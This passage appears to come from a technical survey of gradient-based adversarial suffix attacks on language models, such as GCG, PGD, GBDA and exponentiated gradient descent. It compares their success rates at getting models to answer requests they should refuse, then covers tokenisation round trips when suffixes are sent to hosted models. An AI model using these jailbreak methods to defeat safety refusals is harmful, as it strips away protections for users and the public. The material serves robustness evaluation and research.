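A gradient shortlist helps more when useful swaps are rare. If one in 100 random swaps lowers the loss, 512 random draws include at least one such swap in 99% of steps, so a shortlist can help only by supplying a better one. If one in 10,000 does, the random draws include one in only 5% of steps, and drawing from a shortlist with ten times the share of useful swaps raises this to 40%. Useful swaps probably become rarer as the loss falls, so the gradient may matter most late in a search, or when each step can evaluate only a few candidates.

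In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) compared random with gradient-guided candidates and kept everything else the same, including the starting suffix, the 512 candidates per step and the exact scoring. They found no significant difference in the lowest loss over 50 test cases. With a single run of each method per case, the difference in lowest loss had a standard deviation of 8.4 across cases, which fell to 2.5 when they averaged up to five runs per case. With that averaging, the guided search's lowest loss was 0.2 lower across the 50 cases. The uncertainty on that difference is about ±0.7, so the gradient could still make the target about two and a half times as likely without this test detecting it.

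This result is in tension with that of Geisler and colleagues, who found random swaps consistently worse. The two experiments used different models, and one measured the loss on a fixed text while the other used a grader's verdict on the reply. The most plausible reading of both results is that the gradient helps, but only a little when each step scores hundreds of candidates.

Variation between runs is a problem for any such comparison. When Cardoso and colleagues started GCG several times from the same text, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. Starting from text written by a language model gave a better result than starting from a string of random tokens in 62% of cases. If an evaluator runs two methods once each, from different starting points, the difference between their results may be mostly due to chance.

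### Replacing the gradient with a prediction

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, kept the shortlist but removed the backward pass. They trained a linear map to predict the gradient from the vectors that the model's 18th layer produces for each token during the forward pass. The rest of GCG stayed the same, so the prediction affected only which swaps the program considered, and the program still chose among them by exact loss.

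To train the map, they ran ordinary GCG for 25 steps on each of 80 requests and stored the starting suffix and the suffix after each step, which gave 26 per request. They then added seven variants of each suffix, each with one token changed at random, for a total of 80 × 26 × 8 = 16,640 examples. The map works only for the model and the kind of request it was trained on.

They tested it on Llama 2 and two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, using 320 further requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of requests that a chat model should refuse.

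| Model | Success with exact gradient | Success with predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |

The confidence intervals overlap for all three models. On a second benchmark of 100 requests, the two versions tied at 0% on Qwen3-4B and at 21% on Llama-2-7B. On Qwen2.5-3B, the version using the predicted gradient reached 69% and the other reached 60%, again with overlapping intervals. These searches ran for only 25 steps with a shortlist of 64 tokens per position, so their rates are not comparable with those from 500-step searches.

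The version without a backward pass also got through 1.5 to 3 times as many requests in the same time. Based on the number of passes alone, we would expect a far smaller gain for a search that scores hundreds of candidates per step, so the speed-up may depend heavily on the implementation.

The equal success rates have two possible explanations. The linear map may capture most of the useful information in the gradient, or exact scoring may be so effective that the quality of the shortlist hardly matters. The random baseline that Ciosek and colleagues included can't distinguish between these explanations because it involved no search. For each request, they drew one suffix at random and used it unchanged. This succeeded on 5.9% of the HarmBench requests with Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% with Llama-2-7B. The gap between these figures and those in the table shows the combined effect of the gradient and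 exact scoring. Isolating the gradient's effect would have required a baseline of random swaps followed by the same exact scoring, as in the experiment by Pandya and colleagues.

Their experiments on embeddings give some indirect evidence. In these, the program moved the embedding vectors along the gradient, without exact scoring afterwards to catch bad moves. The predicted gradient gave a lower success rate than the exact one in all 18 HarmBench comparisons. With ten gradient steps on Qwen2.5-3B, the success rate was 72.1% with the exact gradient and 18.7% with the predicted one. These experiments used different maps from the one for GCG, so the comparison is loose, but predictions of this kind were clearly far from perfect. In a separate check on the same model, the predicted and exact gradients had the same sign in only about 60% of their entries, where guessing would give 50%. If the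 map for GCG was similarly rough, the exact scoring must have made up for most of its errors.

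## Relaxing the token choice and rounding it back

GCG works with whole tokens, so it changes only one position per step and uses nearly all its computation to calculate exact losses. A relaxation replaces the choice of one token at each position with a weighted mixture of tokens, so gradient descent can adjust every position at once, using one forward and one backward pass per step. But the program must eventually turn every mixture back into a single token, which may make the loss much higher.

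### Mixtures and the rounding gap

For each position of the suffix, the program stores one non-negative weight per token in the vocabulary, and the weights add up to one. The set of all such weight vectors is called the simplex. For a vocabulary of red, green and blue, the simplex is a triangle with the three one-hot vectors at its corners, and a mixture of 70% red and 30% green lies on the edge between the red and green corners. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. GCG computes the one-hot gradient from the same weighted average, but only at a corner. A relaxed search runs the model on points away from the corners, which don't correspond to any single token.

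To convert the mixture back to tokens, most programs pick the token with the largest weight at each position. This step is called discretisation, and the rounding gap is the difference between the loss of the mixture and the loss of the tokens that replace it. In the one-dimensional example, with a loss of (e − 1)², suppose the only tokens are at 0 and 3. A mixture with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 has an embedding of 1 and a loss of zero. It rounds to the token at 0, which has a loss of 1, so the rounding gap is 1. The token at 3 has a loss of 4, so neither token can match the mixture's loss.

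If we add a token at 1, putting all the weight on it also gives an embedding of 1 and a loss of zero, and rounding changes nothing. The loss is the same as for the earlier mixture because the model receives only the average. In Llama 2, 32,000 weights per position determine 4,096 numbers, so very different mixtures can produce the same embedding, and the loss doesn't steer gradient descent towards the one that rounds well. A mixture can still round well by luck. For example, 60% of the token at 1 and 40% of the token at 3 gives a loss of 0.64, which rounding reduces to zero.

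Rounding a suffix of several tokens can also fail because the weights at separate positions don't record which tokens belong together. Suppose "Good morning" and "Buenos días" both work as a suffix, but a mix of the two doesn't. The search might put 51% on "Good" at the first position and 51% on "días" at the second, with the rest on the other two words. Rounding then gives "Good días". Small rounding errors also add up across positions. If rounding cut the target's probability by 30% at each of 20 positions, and the effects multiplied, less than a thousandth of the probability would remain and the loss would rise by 7.1.

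### Random draws and early rounding

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which searches for a distribution over token sequences instead of a single sequence. GBDA stores one adjustable number for each vocabulary token at each position. A softmax turns the numbers at each position into each token's probability of appearing there.

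GBDA runs the model on random draws from this distribution. An ordinary draw picks one token, and that choice has no derivative, so GBDA uses a smooth substitute called Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise to each stored number, divides the sums by a temperature T, and applies a softmax. Suppose two tokens have equal stored numbers and the noise puts the first ahead by 1. At T = 1, the model receives a mixture of 73% of the first token and 27% of the second. At T = 0.1, the mixture is almost a one-hot vector, with 99.995% of the weight on the first token.

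A low temperature keeps the rounding gap small for each draw, but it makes the gradient unreliable, because most draws give hardly any gradient and a few give a very large one. The derivative of a weight p with respect to the token's own number is p(1 − p)/T. In the example, that is about 0.2 at T = 1 and 0.0005 at T = 0.1. If the noise had left the two tokens tied, the derivative at T = 0.1 would have been 2.5.

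Geisler and colleagues also point out that the temperature sharpens the draws but does not force or even encourage the underlying distribution to settle on one token. If the distribution is split equally between two tokens, half the draws come out close to one and half close to the other, however low the temperature is. The search can end there, with no clear choice of token to round to.

Searching over a distribution gives a guarantee about whole-token sequences that plain mixtures lack. The average loss over these sequences can't be lower than the loss of the best one, so if the average is 2.9, at least one sequence has a loss of 2.9 or less. When the token at each position is chosen independently, this average is the multilinear extension that Xiang and colleagues used for their exact slopes. GBDA estimates the average from draws that are only nearly one-hot, so the guarantee holds only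 approximately. An evaluator can draw whole-token sequences from the finished distribution and test each of them. Guo and colleagues did this against other models, and needed only the labels those models returned, not their probabilities.

PEZ, a method from 2023, avoids the rounding gap by rounding before every run of the model. The program keeps a continuous vector at each position but runs the model on the embedding of the nearest token. It computes the loss and its gradient at that embedding, then applies the gradient step to the continuous vector, so small steps can add up until the nearest token changes.

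In the one-dimensional example with tokens at 0, 1 and 3, suppose the continuous vector starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The slope at the token at 0 is −2, so the vector moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6. The nearest token is now the one at 1, where the loss and the slope are both zero, so the search stops at the right answer. A search that jumped to the token with the best first-order estimate would have gone to 3.

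PEZ always computes the true loss of its current tokens, but it applies the slope measured at those tokens to a vector that lies elsewhere. Without the token at 1, the vector climbs to 1.6, where the nearest token is the one at 3. The slope at 3 is 4, so the vector falls back to 1.2 and climbs again, repeating the cycle forever. In tests by Zou and colleagues, PEZ never produced the exact target. This suggests that such mismatches are a serious problem in real models, although the tests don't isolate the cause.

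### Projected gradient descent

In 2024, Geisler and colleagues adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to test image classifiers, to mixtures of tokens. One step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the current mixtures and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight.
2. Change the weights by a small step against the gradient.
3. Move each position's weights to the nearest point on the simplex.
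4. Adjust them again so that they concentrate on fewer tokens.
5. Pick the token with the largest weight at each position, run the model on these tokens (implementations decode and re-encode them first), and store them if their loss is the lowest so far.

The search normally continues from the mixtures, not from the rounded tokens. If it goes too long without finding better tokens, the program restarts from the best ones it has stored. At the end, it returns the best stored tokens, so a low relaxed loss alone never counts as a result.

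**The simplex projection** (step 3) subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative results to zero, using the amount that makes the final weights add up to one. Suppose the gradient step leaves (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), which adds up to 1.5. Subtracting a third of the excess 0.5 from each weight would make the smallest one negative, so that token's weight becomes zero. The other two add up to 1.4, so subtracting 0.2 from each gives (0.7, 0.3, 0).

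Dividing the weights by their total or applying a softmax would also make them add up to one, but both keep all three tokens. Division gives (0.6, 0.33, 0.07), and a softmax gives (0.47, 0.32, 0.21). *On Implementing Projected Gradient Descent to Attack LLMs*, a programmer's account of rebuilding the method, gives two reasons for preferring the projection: it changes the result of the gradient step as little as possible, and it produces zeros. A large rounding gap is less likely when the mixture has few tokens left.

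**The entropy projection** (step 4) uses the Gini index, which is one minus the sum of the squared weights. The index is 0 for a single token and 1 − 1/n for an even mixture of n tokens. For the weights (0.7, 0.3, 0), it is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42.

Suppose the target is 0.2. All weight vectors with the same index lie at the same distance from the even mixture, so the program only has to move the current vector directly away from that point until it reaches the right distance:

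- The even mixture of the two remaining tokens is (0.5, 0.5, 0).
- The required distance from it is √(1 − 0.2 − 1/2) = 0.548.
- The current distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283.
- Stretching the difference by 0.548/0.283 = 1.94 gives (0.887, 0.113, 0).

The squares of these weights add up to 0.8, so the index is 0.2, as required.

With more tokens, the stretch can make a weight negative, and the program then has to repeat the simplex projection. For example, the stretch turns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.860, 0.228, −0.088), and the simplex projection turns that into (0.816, 0.184, 0). The index is now 0.30, still above the target. A second entropy projection gives (0.887, 0.113, 0). Geisler and colleagues accept this delay because the program repeats the projection at every step anyway and more elaborate procedures did not improve their results.

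The published pseudocode for this step appears to have its condition reversed. It leaves the weights unchanged if the required distance is at least as large as the current one, and moves them otherwise. In the worked example the required distance is larger, so the printed rule would leave (0.7, 0.3, 0) as it is. It would also spread (0.95, 0.05, 0), which has an index of only 0.095, out to (0.887, 0.113, 0), although the step is meant to concentrate the weights.

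The printed condition is probably a misprint, but the available implementation does not settle the question. The code in *On Implementing Projected Gradient Descent to Attack LLMs* copies the condition as printed, while the accompanying text describes the reverse, applying the projection to mixtures that are close to even. An evaluator who writes this step can test it by computing the index before and after the projection. If a mixture's index starts above the target, it should be lower afterwards.

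Geisler and colleagues gradually increase the strength of the projection at the start of a run, so that the search can explore broad mixtures before narrowing them. They then repeatedly lower and reset both the strength and the learning rate. The implementation also uses the current losses of the mixtures and the rounded tokens to calculate the target, so the target can respond to the rounding gap.

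### Adding and removing tokens smoothly

The number of tokens in the suffix is also a discrete choice, and PGD relaxes it in a similar way. Each position i gets a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means the token is fully present and 0 means it is absent. In every attention layer, PGD adds log mᵢ + log mⱼ to the score that determines how much position i attends to position j.

The softmax exponentiates the scores, so adding log mⱼ to position j's score multiplies its attention weight by mⱼ before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If two tokens would each receive half of the attention, but the first has an m of 1 and the second an m of 0.25, they receive 80% and 20% instead. When mⱼ = 0, the other positions receive nothing from position j. The term log mᵢ is the same for every j, so it cancels in the softmax as long as mᵢ is above zero.

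The gradient now includes a slope for each mᵢ, and the program limits the values to between 0 and 1 after each step. This relaxation can also have a rounding gap, because the program must eventually either keep or delete a token with an m of 0.4. Even removing a token with an m of zero can change the loss, because masking leaves the later tokens at their old positions, while deletion moves each of them one position earlier.

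### PGD's results in 2024

Geisler and colleagues compared PGD with GCG and GBDA on 100 requests that a chat model should refuse. After 60 seconds per request on Vicuna, the success rates were 87% for PGD, 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. They judged success by matching phrases in the replies.

PGD worked on 25 requests in parallel, and the 60 seconds are the total time divided by 25, so a real batch ran for 25 minutes. PGD averaged 28.2 steps per second on the same measure, so one step for the whole batch took about 0.9 seconds. This is a fair way to measure the time a large evaluation takes, but an evaluator with only one request probably won't get an answer of the same quality in a minute.

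GCG ran at 0.3 steps per second, so it had taken only about 18 steps by the time of the comparison, whereas Zou and colleagues ran 500. Limited memory also meant that it scored 256 candidates per step instead of the usual 512. It still reached 83%, which suggests that this test was fairly easy on Vicuna, a model from 2023. With 100 requests, the standard error of the difference between 87% and 83% is about 5 percentage points, assuming the two sets of results are independent. The result supports the claim that PGD could match GCG at this time limit, but not that PGD was more effective.

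Geisler and colleagues also tuned PGD, trying 128 configurations on Vicuna with 50 of the requests. They gave GBDA at least as many trials, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain GBDA's 40%.

They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, and measured the mean loss on Vicuna:

| Version of PGD | Mean loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, no entropy projection | 0.092 | 0.014 |
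| Flexible length, no entropy projection | 0.085 | 0.010 |
| Flexible length and entropy projection | 0.078 | 0.009 |

A loss of 0.092 corresponds to a target probability of 91.2%, and a loss of 0.078 to 92.5%. The differences are no larger than the errors, so this experiment doesn't show that either addition helps. Geisler and colleagues credit most of the improvement over GBDA to the relaxation itself, which adjusts the weights directly and projects them back onto the simplex.

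For one request on a model called Falcon, they also counted how many tokens at each position still had a weight above zero. The average fell from about 65,000 to about 10. A suffix of 20 tokens would still have 10²⁰ possible combinations, far fewer than the original 10⁹⁶ but too many to test one by one. They observe that PGD can take many steps to find a better token sequence.

### Multiplying the weights instead of shifting them

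PGD's gradient step takes the weights off the simplex, and the projection brings them back. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, use an update that never leaves it. With a learning rate η and a gradient score g_v for token v, the new weight is

x_v × exp(−η g_v) / z

where z is the sum of all the numerators. The exponential is always positive, so no weight can become negative, and dividing by z makes the weights add up to one.

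The two updates behave quite differently. Suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the gradient is (0, −10, 0) and the learning rate is 0.1. PGD adds 1 to the second weight, and the simplex projection turns (0.6, 1.3, 0.1) into (0.15, 0.85, 0), which removes the third token from the mixture. Exponentiated gradient descent multiplies the second weight by e, about 2.72, then divides by the total to get (0.40, 0.54, 0.07), so the third token loses only about a third of its weight.

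In exact arithmetic, exponentiated gradient descent therefore never removes a token completely, and it can't bring back one whose weight is exactly zero. PGD can do both. A token with little weight also takes longer to become dominant under exponentiated gradient descent. If all 32,000 tokens start with equal weight and one of them gains a factor of e at every step, it needs 11 steps to pass half of the total. With an additive step of the same size, PGD would give it all the weight in one step.

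Biswas and colleagues prove that their basic update converges to a critical point of the relaxed loss if the gradient doesn't change too abruptly and the learning rate is small enough. They say the proof doesn't cover models with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, or the version with the Adam optimiser, which they use in their experiments. The proof also applies only to the mixtures, not to the tokens they round to. In the two-token example, the mixture with an embedding of 1 is a critical point, but it rounds to a token with a loss of 1.

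To bring the mixtures closer to single tokens, Biswas and colleagues add two terms to the loss and increase their strength from 0.00001 to 0.001 during the run. The first is the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position, which is lowest when one token has all the weight. The second is an entropy term that, as printed, favours spread-out mixtures and so works against the first. For two tokens, the sum of these terms is the same for an even mixture as for a single token, and it is lowest when the larger weight is about 0.78.

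The follow-up paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models Using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025), tests the two terms together on 50 requests with Llama 2. The largest weights were markedly higher than in a run with neither term, so the combination did sharpen the mixtures, possibly because the code differs from the printed formula. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two terms, and it measured only how sharp the mixtures were, not whether the rounded tokens worked better.

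### Regularising the embeddings

Another way to limit the rounding gap is to search over embeddings directly, without weights, and keep them from drifting too far from the vocabulary. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty that grows with the squared distance between each suffix embedding and the average of all token embeddings. After the last step, the program replaces each embedding with that of the nearest token.

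They argue that most tokens lie close to the average, so an embedding near it will have tokens nearby. The penalty can stop an embedding from moving far outside the region where tokens lie, but it can't remove the gap, because the average is not a token. Unlike the entropy projection, which favours the corners of the simplex, this penalty pulls every position towards the same point, regardless of which token would be best at that position.

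The same group at Florida State University tested both its methods on 50 requests from each of four collections, or 200 per model. A reply counted as a success if one model classified it as the unwanted behaviour and another gave it a score above 5. The table shows the success rates in per cent. "Rounded embeddings" means gradient descent on embeddings without a penalty, followed by the same replacement with the nearest tokens.

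| Model | GCG | PGD | Rounded embeddings | Exponentiated gradient | Penalised embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 20.5 | 38.0 |
| Vicuna | 25.5 | 29.5 | 19.0 | 31.5 | 63.0 |
| Mistral | 49.5 | 46.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Falcon | 47.5 | 25.0 | 19.5 | 50.5 | 54.5 |
| MPT | 43.0 | 24.5 | 20.5 | 45.5 | 52.0 |

The figures for GCG, PGD and rounded embeddings are identical in the 2024 and 2025 papers, so the last two columns are probably comparable as well. If so, the 2024 penalty did better than the 2025 method, exponentiated gradient descent, on all five models. The 2025 paper reports that its method beats GCG, PGD and rounded embeddings, but its comparison omits the group's 2024 method and AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that works without gradients. AutoDAN's scores in the 2024 paper were higher than those of exponentiated gradient descent on four of the five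 models.

The PGD column may understate how well that method works. Its developers had not published their code, so Biswas and colleagues wrote their own version. They set the step size to 0.01, whereas the programmer's version described above uses a learning rate of 0.325. They also ran every method for the same number of steps, which would give GCG about 90 times as much computing time as PGD at the speeds Geisler and colleagues measured. The two new methods' advantage over GCG is therefore more informative than their advantage over PGD.

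Some of the successes may have little to do with the search. On Llama 2, rounded embeddings had a 6.0% success rate, while Ciosek and colleagues got 8.1% with a single random suffix per request, though on a different set of requests. On Mistral, suffixes that Biswas and colleagues had optimised for Llama 2 worked 47% of the time, compared with 60% for suffixes optimised on Mistral. Testing random suffixes on Mistral would show how much of that 47% is achievable without optimisation.

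### Why a low relaxed loss proves little

Every token sequence is also a mixture, with all the weight on one token at each position, so the lowest loss over mixtures is at most the lowest loss over token sequences. If an evaluator could prove that every mixture of a given length has a high loss, every token sequence of that length would have a high loss too, and the model would be robust against such suffixes for this target. Gradient descent can't prove this, because it only finds a low point near where it started. Even when a mixture has a loss near zero, every token sequence may still have a high loss, as in the example with tokens at 0 and 3.

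Mixtures also give the search far more inputs to choose from. In Llama 2, 20 averaged embeddings contain 81,920 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is about 1.3 million bits, roughly as much as the picture in the earlier comparison, while 20 tokens hold about 300. The averages can't take every value that those bits could represent, but they are still much less restricted than tokens.

Biswas and colleagues report that the median loss fell to almost zero within 200 steps on all the models and collections they tested, yet the success rate on Llama 2 was 20.5%. They don't specify whether they plotted the loss for the mixtures or for the rounded tokens. If it was for the mixtures, much of the progress may have been lost in rounding. If it was for the tokens, at least half the losses were below 0.69, the threshold that guarantees the target. In those cases the reply began as intended, and the graders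 must often have rejected what followed. Either way, an evaluator could not have inferred the success rate from the loss curve.

A program can track the gap by computing both losses at every step. In the runs in *On Implementing Projected Gradient Descent to Attack LLMs*, the loss of the mixtures was noisy but stayed centred on the loss of the rounded tokens, and both went down. The token loss fell in stages, often after many steps without improvement, because a small change in the weights doesn't change the rounded tokens until another token has the largest weight. According to the same account, minimising the mixtures' loss alone is trivial compared with finding tokens that work.

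An evaluator who stops a search when the relaxed loss is low may stop before the search has found tokens with a low loss. Stopping based on the rounded tokens' loss avoids this but requires one more forward pass per step. If the relaxed loss is close to zero while the rounded tokens' loss stays high, the rounding is a more likely cause of the failure than the model, and a search that scores whole tokens may still succeed.

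## Token sequences that no text produces

The tokens that GCG, PGD or another search returns can change when an evaluator sends them to a hosted model as text.

### The round trip

Write t for a token sequence. Decoding t and encoding the resulting text is a round trip:

R(t) = encode(decode(t))

The sequence t is canonical if R(t) = t. A toy tokeniser with four letters, a, b, c and d, shows what happens when it isn't. The tokeniser applies three merges in this order:

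1. b + c → bc
2. a + b → ab
3. c + d → cd

Its seven tokens are the four letters and the three pairs. To encode "abcd", it starts with the single letters and joins b and c first. Because b and c are already joined, a and d stay separate, and the result is [a, bc, d].

A round trip can make a sequence shorter or longer, or replace its tokens without changing their number. The table shows each case for the toy tokeniser, next to a GPT-2 example from Vieira and colleagues.

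| Length after the round trip | Toy tokeniser | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | [a, b] → [ab] | [th, e] → [the] |
| Same | [ab, c] → [a, bc] | [Th, ing] → [T, hing] |
| Longer | [ab, cd] → [a, bc, d] | [Th, inging] → [T, hing, ing] |

In the last row, the toy sequence gets longer because b + c comes before the merges that would form ab and cd.

### Five sequences for one text

Five token sequences decode to "abcd":

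- [a, b, c, d]
- [ab, c, d]
- [a, bc, d]
- [a, b, cd]
- [ab, cd]

Only [a, bc, d] is canonical, and a round trip turns each of the other four into it.

For longer texts, the number of sequences follows a simple rule if every pair of neighbouring letters is a token and there are no longer tokens. Write N(n) for the number of sequences that decode to a text of n letters. The last token covers either one letter, which leaves n − 1 letters to divide up, or two, which leaves n − 2. So

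N(n) = N(n − 1) + N(n − 2)

with N(1) = 1 and N(2) = 2. This gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.6 per letter. A text of 20 letters has 10,946 sequences.

The toy tokeniser has no token for "da", so "abcdabcd" has 5 × 5 = 25 sequences instead of the 34 that the formula gives for eight letters. The number still grows exponentially, because each further "abcd" multiplies it by five. Real vocabularies also contain longer tokens, and the count depends on the vocabulary. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) counts 78 sequences for "Hello, world", and Vieira and colleagues put the number for the same greeting in the hundreds.

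### Why one round trip is enough

An evaluator might worry that the sequence after a round trip could change again on the next one. It can't, provided that decode(encode(s)) = s for every text s. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let s = decode(t). Then R(t) = encode(s).
2. Decoding this gives decode(R(t)) = decode(encode(s)) = s, by the assumption.
3. Encoding again gives R(R(t)) = encode(s) = R(t).

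So R(t) is canonical for every t. The proof doesn't depend on merges, so it holds for other kinds of tokeniser too. Each text s also has exactly one canonical sequence, because encode(s) is canonical by steps 2 and 3, and any canonical t that decodes to s satisfies t = R(t) = encode(s).

The definition of a tokeniser does not include this assumption. In *The Foundations of Tokenization*, Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024) define a tokeniser as any pair of maps between texts and token sequences, then ask what further conditions the pair must meet. In practice, four things can break the assumption or complicate the test.

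Some tokenisers normalise a text before encoding it, for instance by replacing several codes for the same character with a single one. *SentencePiece* (2018) describes a widely used tokeniser library that guarantees only that decoding returns the normalised text. One round trip is still enough if normalising a text twice has the same effect as normalising it once. A rule that goes through the text once and replaces every two spaces with one doesn't meet this condition, because four spaces become two on the first round trip and one on the second. *Morpheus* (2026) presents a tokeniser for Turkish that leaves case, spacing and character codes unchanged, so every text comes back intact.

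Some encoders add a space to the start of a text so that a word gets the same token there as in the middle, and the matching decoder removes it. If the decoder leaves the space in, each round trip adds another and the token sequence keeps changing.

Incomplete characters cause a different problem. Most text is stored in UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character, and a tokeniser that works on bytes can split a character across tokens. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare et al., 2025) gives the example of the logical symbol ∀, whose three bytes might fall into two tokens. Together the tokens decode to ∀, but neither decodes to a character alone. Most decoders insert a replacement character for the incomplete bytes, so the original bytes are lost and the next encoding step encodes the replacement character instead. One round trip is still enough, because the text is now valid, but it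 is no longer the text that the search was working on.

Firestone and colleagues prove that a vocabulary with even one such incomplete token can always produce invalid sequences. This applies to every model family they surveyed, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OpenAI's models since GPT-2. A round trip on raw bytes can miss these sequences, because half a character can survive as bytes. Vieira and colleagues used raw bytes because they were studying BPE itself. Users can't type half a character into a chat window, so an evaluator interested in what users can send should run the test on text.

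The fourth complication is special tokens, which mark points such as the start of the input or the end of a turn. A decoder may omit them or write out their names, and an encoder may read a typed name as either the special token or ordinary text, so the result of a round trip depends on the program's settings. A special token that survives the round trip on the evaluator's machine may still fail on a hosted service that filters user input. Excluding special tokens from the search is therefore the simplest option.

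### Tokens that never appear

Some vocabularies contain ordinary tokens that no text produces. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) gives an example with the toy tokeniser's three merges followed by a fourth, ab + cd → abcd. The encoder can never apply the fourth merge, because joining b and c first always prevents ab and cd from appearing side by side. A search could still choose abcd from the vocabulary, but a round trip would always replace it with [a, bc, d].

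A tokeniser that learned all its merges from a sample of text can produce every token in its vocabulary, because it would have applied each merge somewhere in that sample. Tokens that no text produces mostly come from manual additions and configuration errors. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for them in a range of open models by decoding and re-encoding single tokens. In Cohere's Command R, they found more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that the encoder never produced. The model's weights suggested that these tokens were also absent from its training data.

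### Pairs of neighbours

If each token on its own decodes and re-encodes to itself, a sequence can fail the round trip only because the encoder merges across a boundary between two tokens. Vieira and colleagues prove that, for plain BPE, a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical. The idea behind the proof is that the encoder builds each token as it would in isolation until a merge crosses a boundary. The first such merge joins the end of one token to the start of the next, and it would also have happened if those two tokens had been the whole text.

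The toy tokeniser has 7 × 7 = 49 ordered pairs, and six of them fail: [a, b], [b, c], [c, d], [b, cd], [ab, c] and [ab, cd]. The sequence [ab, bc, d] contains none of these, so it is canonical. A program that swaps one token in a canonical sequence has to check only the two pairs that include the new token.

### Splitting the text before merging

Most tokenisers first split the text into chunks, such as words, numbers and punctuation marks, and then apply their merges only within each chunk. As Zheng and colleagues point out, this is why a word between two spaces gets the same tokens whatever the words around it.

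Pre-splitting can change which sequences are canonical even if the merges stay the same. Suppose the toy tokeniser first cuts the text after every b. It then splits "abcd" into "ab" and "cd" and encodes it as [ab, cd]. This sequence is now canonical, while [a, bc, d] no longer is, and no text can produce the token bc.

Land and Bartolo describe an example in StableLM2, a model from Stability AI. Its tokeniser, modified from one of OpenAI's, has tokens for multi-digit numbers but splits numbers into single digits first, so no text should produce those tokens. The tokens nevertheless survived the first round-trip test because one of the two available versions of the tokeniser had a configuration error.

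Llama 3.1's tokeniser splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes [100, 000, 0]. This split, which involves no merges, makes the grouping a person would use, [1, 000, 000], non-canonical.

Pre-splitting also breaks the rule about pairs, because the chunks can depend on what comes later in the text. In GPT-2, two line breaks at the end of a text share a chunk and merge into one token. If a word follows them, the tokeniser puts each line break in its own chunk and they stay separate. The same pair of tokens can therefore be canonical in one text but not in another. Vieira and colleagues handled such cases with a list of exceptions, which they say occasionally accepts a non-canonical pair. A round trip on the full text is slower but avoids this problem.

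The round trip should also use the same implementation as the model under test. Berglund and van der Merwe compared the merging rules of SentencePiece with those of a Hugging Face tokeniser. SentencePiece returns to the earliest applicable merge in the list after each merge, while the Hugging Face version applies one merge everywhere it can before looking again. If the list has ab + a first and a + b second, SentencePiece turns "abababa" into [aba, b, aba], while the Hugging Face version produces [ab, ab, aba]. The two always agree if every merge comes after the merges that build its parts. According to Vieira and colleagues, GPT-2's list has this property but Llama's does not.

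Splitting at spaces limits how far a merge can extend, but it has little effect on Thai, Chinese or Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, or on program code with the optional spaces removed. Chunks in such texts can be long, so merges can occur across more of the boundaries between tokens.

### Why searches run into them

A search over token numbers can put any token next to any other, and the loss does not penalise pairs that the encoder would never produce. Such pairs are rare in a large vocabulary. GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens form about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and Vieira and colleagues report that nearly all of them are canonical, meaning that the encoder can produce them. But a search can still encounter the rare exceptions, because it tries many suffixes and each 20-token suffix contains 19 pairs.

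If 1% of adjacent token pairs fail the round-trip check, about 2% of swaps in the middle of a canonical suffix will make it non-canonical, because each swap creates two new pairs. That is roughly 10 of the 512 candidates in a GCG step. At the same failure rate, 17% of random 20-token suffixes and 63% of random 100-token suffixes would contain at least one failing pair. With the toy tokeniser, where six of 49 pairs fail, the share is 92% at 20 tokens. Merges between the end of the request and the start of the suffix would raise these figures. PGD can change every position between one rounding and the next, so all 19 pairs in a 20-token suffix may be new each time.

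Taking candidates from the model's own predictions, as ADAPT and BEAST do, can still produce non-canonical sequences, because language models give them some probability despite learning from canonical ones. Vieira and colleagues measured how much probability falls on canonical sequences in three sizes of GPT-2 and three of Llama. Their figures imply that when these models generate text freely, between a quarter and a little over half of the outputs are canonical from start to finish. These shares are rough, because they rely on the pair test with its list of exceptions, and longer outputs have more chances for an error. Many of the non-canonical pairs were common words split into the wrong pieces, such as "normal" followed by "ized".

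Of the token sequences that decode to a given text, the models don't always give the canonical one the highest probability. For one Wikipedia passage, Vieira and colleagues found that the canonical sequence ranked fourth among those they compared, with 2.7% of the probability under GPT-2.

### How models respond

A non-canonical sequence is unfamiliar input to a model trained only on canonical ones, even when it decodes to an ordinary sentence. Zheng and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving three chat models the same questions in different tokens. They either split the canonical tokens further at random or broke the text into single characters. The table shows the percentage of normal performance that remained, averaged over 20 benchmarks.

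| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

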